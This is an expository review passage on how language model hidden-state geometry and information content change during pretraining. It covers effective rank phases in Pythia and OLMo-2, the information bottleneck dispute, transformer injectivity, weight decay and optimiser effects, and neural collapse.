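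In the toy model, the contraction depends on unequal frequencies, limited room and the form of the loss. Language models share all three, so the explanation is plausible. But it has a single linear step where a transformer has many layers, and the toy model's inputs are perpendicular to one another, so changing θ for one example does not affect the representation of any other. Training a language model on text with evened-out token frequencies would test the explanation more directly by showing whether the contraction disappears, but Li and colleagues did not run that experiment.

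### Removing the dominant directions

The result for OLMo-2 7B in the previous section suggests that the contraction does not concentrate the model's learned information in a few dominant directions, and Li and colleagues found the same in five other models. The table gives the fraction of SciQ questions answered correctly, where guessing would score about 0.25.

| Model | All directions | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
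|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.866 | 0.855 | 0.232 | 0.324 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.884 | 0.880 | 0.219 | 0.317 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.953 | 0.943 | 0.199 | 0.326 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

Pythia-1B did no better than guessing when it kept only its ten highest-variance directions, and slightly better than normal when only those ten were removed. Removing the top 50 never lowered any model's accuracy by much more than one percentage point. These directions may reflect large differences between texts, such as style or subject, that don't help the model choose among four answers.

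This rules out the idea that the knowledge needed for SciQ is in the dominant directions, but a small set of other directions could still hold most of it. Li and colleagues ranked directions by variance, not by relevance to the task, and removing 50 of Pythia-1.4B's 2,048 directions leaves 1,998. The experiment also gives only one result per model, rather than one per checkpoint, so it can't show whether the minor directions matter more or less after the contraction.

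*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) divides the variance in hidden states by source instead of by direction. It groups the states by the token that actually came next, then sorts those tokens into ten broad categories. Some of the variance is between categories, some is between tokens in the same category, and the rest is between different contexts that lead to the same token, such as passages in which the next word is "bank". In 13 of 14 finished models, context accounted for 79% to 91% of the variance and the broad categories for 4% to 12%.

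In Pythia, the categories' share of variance jumped between steps 32 and 64 and peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps. By the middle of training it had dropped to between 5% and 7%, and in four of six model sizes it later grew again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. The share due to context fell and recovered correspondingly. OLMo-2 followed a similar course, meeting three of the four criteria that Abrahao had set in advance. These results measure shares of variance rather than numbers of directions, so they do not directly confirm the three phases, but they are hard to reconcile with a steady movement toward a few distinct clusters.

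Late in training, image classifiers give all the images of one class almost the same representation, which researchers call neural collapse. Abrahao argues that language models cannot do this because they need the variation. If "he" and "she" belong to one category and the choice between them depends on the earlier text, the hidden states before those two words have to differ. For categories of two tokens, Abrahao proves that the spread of the hidden states must be at least proportional to the information that context gives about the choice. This lower bound is loose, since the measured variance along the direction that decides between the two tokens was typically 21 times the minimum.

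### Repeat measurements

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same sequence in Pythia-1.4B with a different measure, the participation ratio among the tokens within each document. The measurements covered the second half of the network's layers and used 96 long books, scientific papers and government reports. Over 19 checkpoints, the ratio dropped sharply, recovered, and declined again late in training. The phases therefore do not depend on using one last-token state per passage.

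Billa measured the effective rank of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion weights, using the original RankMe, which is based on singular values. On seven sets of prompts, covering grammar, arithmetic, factual recall and other abilities, effective rank fell by 50% to 90% from the start of training to a low between steps 32 and 256, then partly recovered. The later contraction was much smaller. On general text, the effective rank of the 2.8B model fell 7%, from 520 to 484, between step 100,000 and the end of training at step 143,000.

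These papers add new measures and prompts but few new training runs. Pythia's models share an architecture and training data, so their agreement could partly reflect choices EleutherAI made for all of them. There is less evidence from other models. Using their information measure, Conklin and colleagues saw expansion and compression in SmolLM2 1.7B but little compression in its smaller versions, whose published checkpoints begin rather late in training. An earlier paper, *The Shape of Learning* (2023), found that intrinsic dimension rose sharply early in training and then declined, which resembles the expansion and contraction without the initial collapse.

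The initial collapse may be due more to random starting weights than to learning itself. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compares two models trained on time series (sequences of measurements over time). One started with random weights, and its effective rank collapsed in nearly every layer before expanding. The other started with a language model's weights, and its effective rank on time series decreased only moderately. Its effective rank on text collapsed, which the researchers interpret as the model forgetting language.

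### Whether there is an overall trend

Whether effective rank falls over pretraining depends on where the comparison starts. In Billa's measurements, it fell during warmup and then partly recovered, so the trained models had a lower effective rank than the untrained ones but a higher one than at the warmup low point. Someone comparing only the first and last checkpoints would conclude that training compresses representations, but someone who skipped the first few hundred steps, perhaps because no earlier checkpoints were available, could conclude the opposite.

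The untrained network is a poor reference point because its geometry depends on how large developers make the random weights. Song and colleagues filled the layers of eight existing models with random numbers of various sizes, in 156 combinations. The tokens of a document mostly varied in few directions when the weights were small and in many when they were large. In the untrained Pythia-1.4B, the deeper layers fell in the same region as in trained models on a chart of the participation ratio against how distinct the documents were from one another. These measures, taken from a single snapshot, therefore could not distinguish the trained network from the untrained one.

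It is also unclear how effective rank changes near the end of training. In OLMo-2 7B, Li and colleagues saw signs of further expansion and contraction late in pretraining, so the third phase may not be the last. In a separate experiment with OLMo-2 1B, they report that longer pretraining was associated with higher effective rank. This seems to conflict with the negative correlation between effective rank and SciQ accuracy in the same model, since accuracy generally improves with training. The two analyses may cover different parts of the run, but either way the contraction does not continue steadily to the end.

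The evidence is also limited because Li and colleagues studied only models with at most 12 billion weights, trained mainly on English with the standard objective. The early collapse and recovery have the best support, since they recur across model sizes, prompts and measures. The later contraction appears in several models, but its extent varies and longer training might reverse it.

### Entropy in the gradients

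*Collective variables of neural networks* (Tovey, Krippendorf and colleagues, 2024) measured the entropy of a different object, the neural tangent kernel, and found that it rose more often than it fell. For each input, a network has a gradient, a list of how much its output would change if each weight were increased slightly on its own. The kernel is a table of the dot products between the gradients of every pair of inputs. Its entropy is calculated from its eigenvalues after each is divided by their sum.

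For two inputs with gradients of the same length, the entropy is 0 if the gradients point the same way, because any update that changes one output changes the other equally. If the gradients are perpendicular, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, and an update can change either output without affecting the other. High entropy therefore means training can change the outputs for different inputs separately.

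Tovey and colleagues trained networks of various widths and depths to recognise handwritten digits. In most of them, entropy dropped at the start, while the loss was falling fastest. It stayed low in small networks but rose again in larger ones, which generally also reached a lower loss. Entropy rose without an initial drop in five other networks, including an image classifier, a transformer that labelled parts of speech in ancient Greek, and an agent that learned to play Pong. The Pong agent's entropy jumped just before its scores began to improve.

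The missing drop may be an artefact of timing. For these five networks, Tovey and colleagues calculated the entropy only once every 10 to 1,000 passes through the data, and they suggest that a single pass contained enough updates to take a network past the compression stage. They also used samples of 20 inputs, which limits the entropy to at most ln 20, or about 3.0.

This result can coexist with the contraction in Pythia, because the gradient of an input depends on every weight in the network, while effective rank describes the hidden states at one layer. But it weakens the general assumption that learning means falling entropy. Tovey and colleagues call a fall in the kernel's entropy "information compression" and a rise "structure formation", and they propose that the rise marks the onset of deep learning.

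## Whether training discards information about the input

Unlike effective rank, mutual information depends on which input produced which hidden state, and researchers use it to study whether a network discards details of its input during training. In the strictest sense, language models discard no information about the prompt, because different prompts produce different hidden states throughout training. By a coarser measure, some models separate their inputs less sharply late in pretraining, but researchers disagree about what this measure captures and whether it is related to good performance.

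### Mutual information and the information bottleneck

The mutual information between an input X and its hidden state Z is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X)

H(X|Z) is the average entropy that remains in the input once the hidden state is known. The eight equally likely animals in the opening section have an entropy of 3 bits. If the hidden state shows only whether an animal is large or small, four candidates remain, with an entropy of 2 bits, so the mutual information is 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

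Rotating, stretching or bending the hidden states doesn't change their mutual information with the input, as long as the transformation is reversible. By the data processing inequality, a layer computed only from the previous layer can lose information about the input but can't add any.

A network also has an output Y to predict, such as a label or the next token. The information bottleneck method defines the best representation as the one that minimises

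I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

where β sets how much a bit about the output is worth. Suppose the task is to tell whether an animal eats meat. A representation that keeps all three facts about the animal scores 3 − β, one that keeps only its diet scores 1 − β, and one that keeps nothing scores 0. Keeping only the diet always beats keeping everything, and it beats keeping nothing if β is above 1.

The information plane is a chart with I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(Y;Z) on the vertical. Conklin and colleagues call I(X;Z) complexity and I(Y;Z) expressivity, and they call expressivity divided by complexity "optimality". For example, a hypothetical checkpoint with a complexity of 0.20 and an expressivity of 0.15 has an optimality of 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. If further training lowers complexity to 0.16 and leaves expressivity unchanged, optimality rises to 0.15/0.16, or about 0.94. The representation then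 predicts the output as well as before while containing less information about the input.

### The dispute over small networks

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed judging each network layer by its position on this plane. They argued that compression is necessary for generalisation, meaning good performance on new inputs. Their argument uses a bound on the error of an estimate from n training examples. The bound is proportional to K/√n, where K is roughly 2 to the power I(X;Z), the number of inputs the representation can tell apart. Three extra bits multiply K by 8, so a network would need 64 times as many examples to keep the same guarantee. But this is a worst-case bound, and a network with a poor guarantee may still generalise well.

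This paper describes how information should change from one layer to the next. Conklin and colleagues credit it with predicting two phases of training, but those come from a later experiment. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks to sort patterns of 12 binary digits into two classes. There are 4,096 such patterns, so identifying one takes 12 bits, while identifying its class takes about 1 bit. Each neuron's output passed through tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. To measure information, they divided this range into 30 bins.

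Over the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the class. For most of the remaining 10,000 or so passes, they slowly lost information about the input. The change came at about the point where the gradients' variation between batches exceeded the size of their average. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that the weights were then drifting almost at random, constrained only to keep the training error low, and that this drift erased irrelevant detail. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, compression also erased information about the class.

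Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result and then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more common function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers. The same happened in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, using a different method of estimating information.

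A single neuron can show why. Suppose its input is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and it multiplies that input by a weight, which usually grows during training. The tanh column below uses 30 bins from −1 to 1, and the ReLU column uses 100 bins from 0 to 10, its largest output.

| Weight | Measured information with tanh | Measured information with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
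| 1 | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 5 | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |

With a large weight, tanh pushes every output close to −1 or 1, so the outputs fall into only two bins and the measured information falls. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep moving apart as the weight grows.

Saxe and colleagues also found compression when they computed every update from the whole dataset, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause it. Compression did not track generalisation either. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed while overfitting, and some networks with linear neurons generalised well without compressing. In one experiment, a linear network received 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that did not. Its information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, but its information about the input as a whole did not fall. The network dropped irrelevant information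 while it learned the relevant part, with no separate compression phase.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) raised a more basic objection, that binning can make information appear lost when it isn't. In the example above, a tanh neuron with a weight of 5 outputs about 0.99991 for an input of 1 and 0.999999996 for an input of 2. Both outputs fall into the last bin, but they differ, so they still distinguish the two inputs. For almost any choice of weights, a tanh network gives all 4,096 patterns different hidden states, and the true mutual information stays at 12 bits throughout training. When Goldfeld and colleagues used narrower bins, the measured curves levelled off at 12 bits. With continuous inputs, the true mutual information is infinite.

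To get a meaningful measure of information, Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to every neuron's output, which made very similar hidden states indistinguishable. Mild noise barely affected performance, and digit classifiers made about 50 validation errors with or without it. In the noisy version of Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network, information fell during training when the hidden states of inputs from the same class clustered together. Binned entropy followed the same course. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier experiments had measured clustering.

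On this account, the activation function matters only because it affects clustering. They found compression in a linear network, and in a small example with leaky ReLU, which has no flat region. They also trained the tanh network with a constraint that stopped its neurons from saturating. This network didn't compress, but it classified 98% of test inputs correctly, compared with 97% for the one that did. The difference is small, but the result shows that a network can generalise without compressing.

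Later experiments have not settled the matter. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review, calls the results inconsistent. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which defends the two-phase account, lists several findings of compression in ReLU networks and in image models trained on the large ImageNet dataset. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Gabrié and colleagues found that ReLU networks can compress if the input contains information irrelevant to the task. These results contradict the simple rule that tanh networks compress and ReLU networks do not.

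### Language models keep the exact input

The objection about exact information also applies to language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a standard transformer almost surely gives every prompt a different last-token hidden state, before training and after any finite number of training steps.

The proof starts with two prompts and the squared distance between their hidden states. This distance varies analytically with the model's weights, which is a strong form of smoothness. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve in a plane has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which the distance is not zero, so it can be zero only on a set with no volume. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same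 hidden state. A step of gradient descent can't flatten a region of possible weights into a set with no volume, so the probability is still zero after training.

The proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which could in principle make two different hidden states identical. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared billions of pairs of prompts in six models. No pair had identical hidden states, and even the closest pairs differed by far more than rounding error.

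They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the hidden states of all its tokens at one layer. It tries vocabulary items in the first position until one produces the right hidden state, then repeats this for each later position. Recovering a prompt from the last hidden state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) similarly separates the existence of a single correct answer from the difficulty of computing it.

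If every prompt has its own hidden state, the exact mutual information between prompt and hidden state equals the entropy of the prompts, which training cannot change. The exact mutual information between hidden state and output is also fixed, because the last hidden state determines the prompt and so contains everything the prompt reveals about the next token, even in an untrained model. Every checkpoint would therefore sit at the same point on an exact information plane, and any movement on a measured plane must come from the measurement's limited resolution. That movement can still be informative, because later layers may be unable to use extremely small differences between hidden states.

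### Language models on the information plane

Conklin and colleagues measured complexity and expressivity across the pretraining of OLMo-2, using 10,000 passages of at most 512 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text. They used soft-entropy estimates, averaged over all layers and scaled so that the largest possible entropy is 1.

The input to a language model is all the text so far, but most long passages occur only once, so it is impossible to estimate how the hidden states vary for a given passage. Conklin and colleagues therefore use short runs of tokens as the input instead. At the token level, X is only the current token. For each token, such as "bank", they collect the hidden states from every occurrence and calculate their entropy. H(Z|X) is the average of these entropies, weighted by how common each token is. Subtracting it from the entropy of all the hidden states together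 gives the complexity, which is high if the states for each token form a tight group and zero if they are spread as widely as the whole set.

Expressivity is calculated the same way, but with the hidden states grouped by the next token. The bigram, trigram and quadgram levels group them by the last two, three or four tokens, and by the same number of following tokens. Conklin and colleagues include more than the next token because later predictions also depend on the current hidden state, so they affect how training changes it.

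OLMo-2 7B went through two phases. Expressivity and complexity first rose together. Then, around when the loss began to level off, complexity fell and the ratio of expressivity to complexity moved toward 1. At the token level, expressivity stayed roughly constant while complexity fell, as in the invented example. At the trigram and quadgram levels, both fell. Conklin and colleagues suggest that this happened because the text before and after a given point comes from the same source, so a model can hardly compress one without compressing the other. They also found the two phases when they used instruction data or exam questions instead of C4.

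The 32B model followed a similar course. OLMo-2 1B completed the expansion but then oscillated and moved slowly away from a ratio of 1. Conklin and colleagues infer that a model may need a certain number of weights to compress data of a given complexity.

Results from Pythia complicate that explanation. The 1.4B model compressed, while the 6.9B model was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues point out that Pythia trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for OLMo-2. They suggest that less data might be easier for a small model to compress but might leave a larger one undertrained. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. Testing it would require training models of several sizes on several amounts of the same data.

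### What the bound means

Conklin and colleagues describe a ratio of 1 between expressivity and complexity as the information bottleneck bound and conclude that pretraining approaches optimal compression. They acknowledge that the true frontier, the best expressivity possible at each level of complexity, is generally lower than this bound.

The best achievable ratio of expressivity to complexity can be well below 1. Suppose X is a fair coin toss and Y is a report of it that is wrong one time in ten. A representation that stores X exactly has a complexity of 1 bit but an expressivity of only 0.53 bits, because X doesn't fully predict Y. Storing a noisy version of X raises the ratio a little, but never above 0.64, so even a perfect compressor would look far from optimal if judged against a ratio of 1. Likewise, the current token only partly predicts the next one, so a language model's distance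 from the line doesn't show how close it is to the best possible compression.

Conklin and colleagues could calculate a frontier numerically only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens. They used the result to check where the frontier levels off, and found that the models' complexity was well below that point. They assumed that the frontier is a straight line below that point.

The line may not be a limit in this setting. For the data processing inequality to guarantee that expressivity can't exceed complexity, the hidden state must depend only on X. But a language model's hidden state also depends on earlier text, which X leaves out. Suppose that in a set of three-token texts, the last token always repeats the first, while the middle one is random. A hidden state at the middle token that stored only the first token would have zero complexity at the token level but would predict the next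 token perfectly. Some of the quadgram estimates appear to cross the line. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to noise from sparse data, and the missing context could be another reason.

Sparse data also affects the comparison between levels. Ratios were closer to 1 for longer runs of tokens, which Conklin and colleagues interpret as better compression of contextual information. But if every run of four tokens occurred only once in the sample, grouping hidden states by either the preceding or the following tokens would put each state in its own group. H(Z|X) and H(Z|Y) would then be identical, and the ratio would be exactly 1 whatever the model had learned. This is an extreme case, since real samples contain some repeated runs, but the bias grows with the length of the run, so it affects the token-level results least. Conklin and colleagues claim only to measure entropies relative to a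 fixed sample that allows comparisons, not the models' true entropies.

Finally, a fall in complexity at the token level may mean that the model is using more context. Suppose the total entropy stays at 0.80 while the average entropy within each token's group rises from 0.60 to 0.64. Complexity then falls from 0.20 to 0.16. This would happen if the states for "bank" in passages about money moved away from those in passages about rivers. The hidden state would contain less information about the current token but possibly more about the text before it. Complexity also falls at the trigram level in OLMo-2 7B, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation for that model, since the trigram measurement counts the last three tokens as input. But that measurement still leaves out the other 500 or so tokens of context.

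### Compression and performance

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models from six families, averaging each model's scores on six benchmarks. The table gives the rank correlation of this average with each token-level measure and with preference information. Preference information is the mutual information between a model's hidden states and whether people preferred or rejected the response it was processing.

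| Measure | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 |
| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Models that kept less information about the current token tended to score higher, while expressivity alone predicted almost nothing about scores. The ratio of the two was a better predictor than either alone, but its correlation of 0.52 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the models' rankings.

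The ratio predicted scores in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not in instruction following, where the correlation was 0.07. The instruction benchmark checks requirements such as word counts and formatting, which a model could fail to meet even if it represents web text well. Preference information did predict instruction following, with a correlation of 0.39. But Conklin and colleagues note that the preferred responses in their data were often more correct or relevant, so this measure may partly reflect how well a model recognises a good answer.

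None of these correlations shows that compression improves performance. A developer with better data and a better training recipe might produce models with both higher scores and lower complexity. Conklin and colleagues also calculated correlations that control for the number of weights, but not for data or recipe. Models in the same family share much of their data and recipe, so the 47 models amount to fewer than 47 independent cases.

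*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) shows how misleading such correlations can be. It examines 108 OLMo models trained with different settings, focusing on the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the last hidden state into a score for each token. Models with higher rank generally performed better, but there were many exceptions in both directions. The rank depended more on training settings, such as batch size, than on how good the model was. Geometric measures of the last layer's representations were no more reliable. None of these measures is mutual information, so the result doesn't contradict Conklin and colleagues, but the correlation they found could also come from training settings.

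They suggest stopping pretraining when the ratio no longer improves, or using the ratio to choose between checkpoints, but leave testing these uses to future work. Training otherwise identical models with and without pressure to compress would test more directly whether compression helps.

### Whether this answers the earlier objections

The language model results answer part of the objection from Saxe and colleagues. Hidden states in OLMo-2 have no fixed upper and lower limits, and the soft-entropy estimator doesn't depend on their length. Growing weights therefore can't produce apparent compression by pushing values to the ends of a fixed range, as they did with tanh. Two phases also appear in models much larger than the original networks.

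Goldfeld and colleagues' objection still applies to the soft-entropy estimator, which blurs the hidden states by an amount that the researchers choose, much as the bins did. This blurring is not part of the model. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues strengthens the objection by showing that exact information stays constant in transformers as well. In OLMo-2 7B, the hidden states become less separated by token at a given resolution. This is a real change in the representations, and "clustering" describes it more accurately than "forgetting", the word in the title of Conklin and colleagues' paper.

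The work by Conklin and colleagues also doesn't establish whether compression causes generalisation. Saxe and colleagues and Goldfeld and colleagues found networks that generalised without compressing, and a correlation across finished models can't explain those cases. Conklin and colleagues didn't test Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's proposal that randomness in the updates drives compression.

### Information compression and spectral compression

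Researchers have measured both effective rank and information in OLMo-2 7B, so the two can be compared. Li and colleagues found the three phases of effective rank in this model, and Conklin and colleagues found that its complexity rose and then fell. The two patterns look roughly similar in this model, but they don't match in other models.

| Model | Effective rank after its expansion | Complexity after its initial rise |
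|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | Contracts, then shows signs of a further cycle | Falls, and the ratio moves toward 1 |
| OLMo-2 1B | Contracts | Oscillates, and the ratio moves away from 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Contracts | Falls |
| Pythia-6.9B | Contracts | Still expanding late in training |

Some of the disagreement may come from the two groups using different tokens and layers. Layer choice is unlikely to be the main reason, since Li and colleagues saw the same phases at other depths. Neither group calculated both quantities from the same hidden states.

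Even with identical data, one kind of compression can occur without the other. Suppose a model has only four possible hidden states, at the corners of a square, and uses them equally often. At an early checkpoint, each of four tokens has its own corner, so the current token can be identified from the hidden state and complexity is 2 bits. At a later checkpoint, the corner depends entirely on earlier text, and every token appears equally often at all four corners, so complexity is zero. Effective rank is still 2 because the set of hidden states hasn't changed.

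Hidden states can also come to vary along fewer directions without losing information, like the eight animals spaced along one line in the opening section.

Effective rank can rise while information about the input falls. Suppose an image classifier's hidden states start out scattered over a plane, so their effective rank is at most 2 and nearly every image is distinguishable. Training then gathers them into ten tight clusters, one for each of ten equally common classes, with every cluster the same distance from every other. At a resolution too coarse to separate images within a cluster, the information about the input has fallen to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. But ten points at equal distances from one another span nine dimensions, so the effective rank has risen to 9.

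## Why gradient descent might produce compact representations

The next-token loss has no term that rewards compact representations, so any compression must come from how training lowers the loss or from something developers add to it. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, mostly for much simpler networks, and not all of their assumptions hold for language models.

### Strong patterns first

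Each layer of a linear network only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Two such layers compute y = W₂W₁x. A single layer could compute the same function, but adding the second changes how the network learns. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) calculated how this learning proceeds over time.

The analysis assumes whitened inputs, whose components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The correlations between inputs and correct outputs then separate into independent patterns. Each pattern links one direction in the input to one direction in the output, and its singular value s is the strength of that link. In data about living things, the difference between plants and animals might be a strong pattern because it predicts many properties, while the difference between two species of finch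 would be a weak one.

Suppose the first layer passes on a pattern with weight a and the second with weight b. The network then reproduces the pattern with strength u = ab, and learning is complete when u = s. In suitable units of time, gradient descent with small steps gives

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

As in Li and colleagues' toy model, each weight changes in proportion to the other, so progress is slow at first. If they start out equal, the equations combine into

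du/dt = 2u(s − u)

A small u grows roughly as e^(2st), so the time needed to learn a pattern is roughly proportional to 1/s. The table shows two patterns with strengths of 4 and 1, both starting at u = 0.001. The hidden layer's variance along a pattern is proportional to a², which equals u, so the same numbers also give the layer's effective rank.

| Time | Strong pattern | Weak pattern | Effective rank |
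|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 1.55 |
| End | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.65 |

Effective rank falls almost to 1 and then recovers, much like the early collapse and expansion in Pythia and OLMo-2. But it doesn't fall again, so this mechanism alone can't explain the later contraction in those models. Low rank is temporary here unless training stops early or the hidden layer is too narrow for every pattern, in which case the network keeps the strongest ones.

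The calculation also depends on small starting weights. Saxe and colleagues found similar learning curves in a network with tanh neurons, but warned that the similarity probably depends on the task.

### Weight decay and the optimiser

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and it can make low rank permanent. In the two-layer network it acts roughly like adding a penalty of (λ/2)(a² + b²) to the loss, which equals λu when a and b are equal. For each pattern, training then minimises

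½(s − u)² + λu

The minimum is at u = s − λ, or at zero if s is smaller than λ. With λ = 1.5, the two patterns in the table would end at strengths of 2.5 and 0, leaving an effective rank of 1. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) derive this result in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* and point out that it depends on having two layers. In a single layer, the same penalty would divide both strengths by 1 + λ, giving 1.6 and 0.4, so both patterns would remain.

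Transformers contain matrix products of this kind in attention, the operation that lets one token's hidden state take in information from others. The query and key weights together determine which tokens to draw on, and the value and projection weights determine what to pass along. Kobayashi and colleagues proved that, long before training finishes, weight decay on two such factors starts to act as a penalty on the sum of their product's singular values.

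They also trained language models with 125 million weights and found that stronger weight decay lowered the rank of both products. Moderate decay slightly reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error. In one set of runs, perplexity was 11.63 with no decay on the attention weights, 11.52 with a decay of 0.1 and 11.58 with 0.25.

The effect was weaker in a larger model. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained versions of OLMo-2 1B and found that the attention products were almost full rank with the usual weight decay of 0.1. Raising the decay to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but barely changed the rank of the other product. The attention weights of the published OLMo-2 1B are also nearly full rank, yet its hidden states contract during pretraining, so low-rank attention is unlikely to cause that contraction.

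Weight decay may still make representations more orderly in another way. Han and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict a text's sentiment or topic from a model's hidden states, and the classifiers were generally more accurate on models trained with stronger decay. Those models also learned new tasks better during fine-tuning, sometimes despite a slightly higher pretraining loss.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also matters. AdamW is a standard choice. The newer Muon makes each update about equally strong in all its directions. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) compares the two using stable rank, which is high when a weight table acts with similar strength in many directions. In a small language model trained on Shakespeare, stable rank collapsed under AdamW but not under Muon, which also reached a lower validation loss.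 In a small image model, stable rank did not collapse under AdamW, which did better than Muon.

These are ranks of weights, which need not match the ranks of hidden states. If all the inputs to a full-rank table lie along a single line, so do the hidden states it produces. But *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports that the representations themselves had a higher effective rank, averaged across layers, with Muon than with Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based. The paper also proves, for a simplified model, that this difference holds when both optimisers have reached the same loss. Some of the compactness in trained networks may therefore be a side effect of the optimiser that doesn't affect how well they predict.

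The data can have a similar effect. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that the stable rank of attention weights drops sharply early in language pretraining and then levels off. When the researchers first trained models on formal logical derivations, the stable rank kept falling throughout that initial stage, but with other artificial data it soon leveled off.

### Neural collapse

Image classifiers can reach a much stricter kind of order. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 models on seven image datasets and kept going long after the models had stopped making errors on the training images. Four changes occurred together at the last layer:

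- The representations of all the training images in a class converged on their average.
- The class averages became equally long, measured from their common centre, and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible.
- The output weights for each class came to point in the same direction as that class's average.
- The network's decision reduced to choosing the class with the nearest average.

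With three classes, the averages form an equilateral triangle, and with four, a tetrahedron. For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two averages is −1/(C − 1).

Training with cross-entropy continues to change a classifier that is already always right, because gradient descent can still lower the loss by widening the gap between the correct class's score and the others. Suppose there are ten classes and the correct one scores m higher than each of the others. The loss is then ln(1 + 9e^(−m)), which is 0.059 when m is 5 and 0.0004 when m is 10.

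Variation within a class also raises the loss if it makes the leads uneven. If half the images have a lead of 4 and half have a lead of 6, the average loss is 0.087, compared with 0.059 if every image has a lead of 5. Weight decay limits how far the network can increase the leads by making its weights larger, so it favours arrangements that separate the classes well without large weights. If all the classes are the same size, equal spacing between them is the natural result.

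This argument holds only if there are enough dimensions for the equal angles, the classes are balanced, similar inputs have the same label, and training continues past zero error.

Collapse also isn't always beneficial. In the experiments by Papyan and colleagues, accuracy on new images improved as collapse progressed. But *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse on the training images doesn't carry over to test images, and that in several settings more collapse coincided with worse test performance.

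### What happens in language models instead

Predicting the next token is also classification, with one class for each token in the vocabulary, but language models meet none of these conditions. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) note that GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 one of about 128,000. Spacing C classes equally takes C − 1 dimensions, and language models' representations have far fewer than that, so the exact arrangement is impossible.

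More dimensions would not resolve ambiguous text. In TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-written stories, over half the text sequences start with "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of those continue with a comma. At the start of a sequence, those four words always produce the same hidden state, which can't lie at both the average for the comma and the average for another token that follows them.

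Wu and Papyan therefore measured how close language models come to collapse. They trained 230 models on TinyStories, with 3.4 million to 205 million weights and hidden states of 64 to 1,024 numbers. The stories used 29,233 different tokens.

Larger models, and those trained for longer, had less variation within each token's group relative to the distances between groups. The group averages also spread more evenly over a sphere, which is possible even when they can't all be at equal angles to each other. The models' predictions more often matched the token with the nearest average. But the output weights did not consistently line up with the averages as the models grew.

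Most of these changes were associated with lower validation loss, perhaps only because larger models show both. To check, Wu and Papyan compared 21 small models that differed only in the order of their training data. Among these, the evenness of the averages accounted for 49% of the variation in loss and the tightness of the groups for 19%. So some of the relationship doesn't depend on size, although it might not hold in much larger models.

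Training can also tend toward collapse without coming close to it. Wu and Papyan considered collapse highly improbable in language models because the conditions are so unfavourable.

### Alignment among representations, weights and gradients

Liu Ziyin and three colleagues proposed the Canonical Representation Hypothesis in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*. It extends the idea of an orderly end state to other layers and tasks. The hypothesis concerns fully connected layers, in which every output number depends on every input number.

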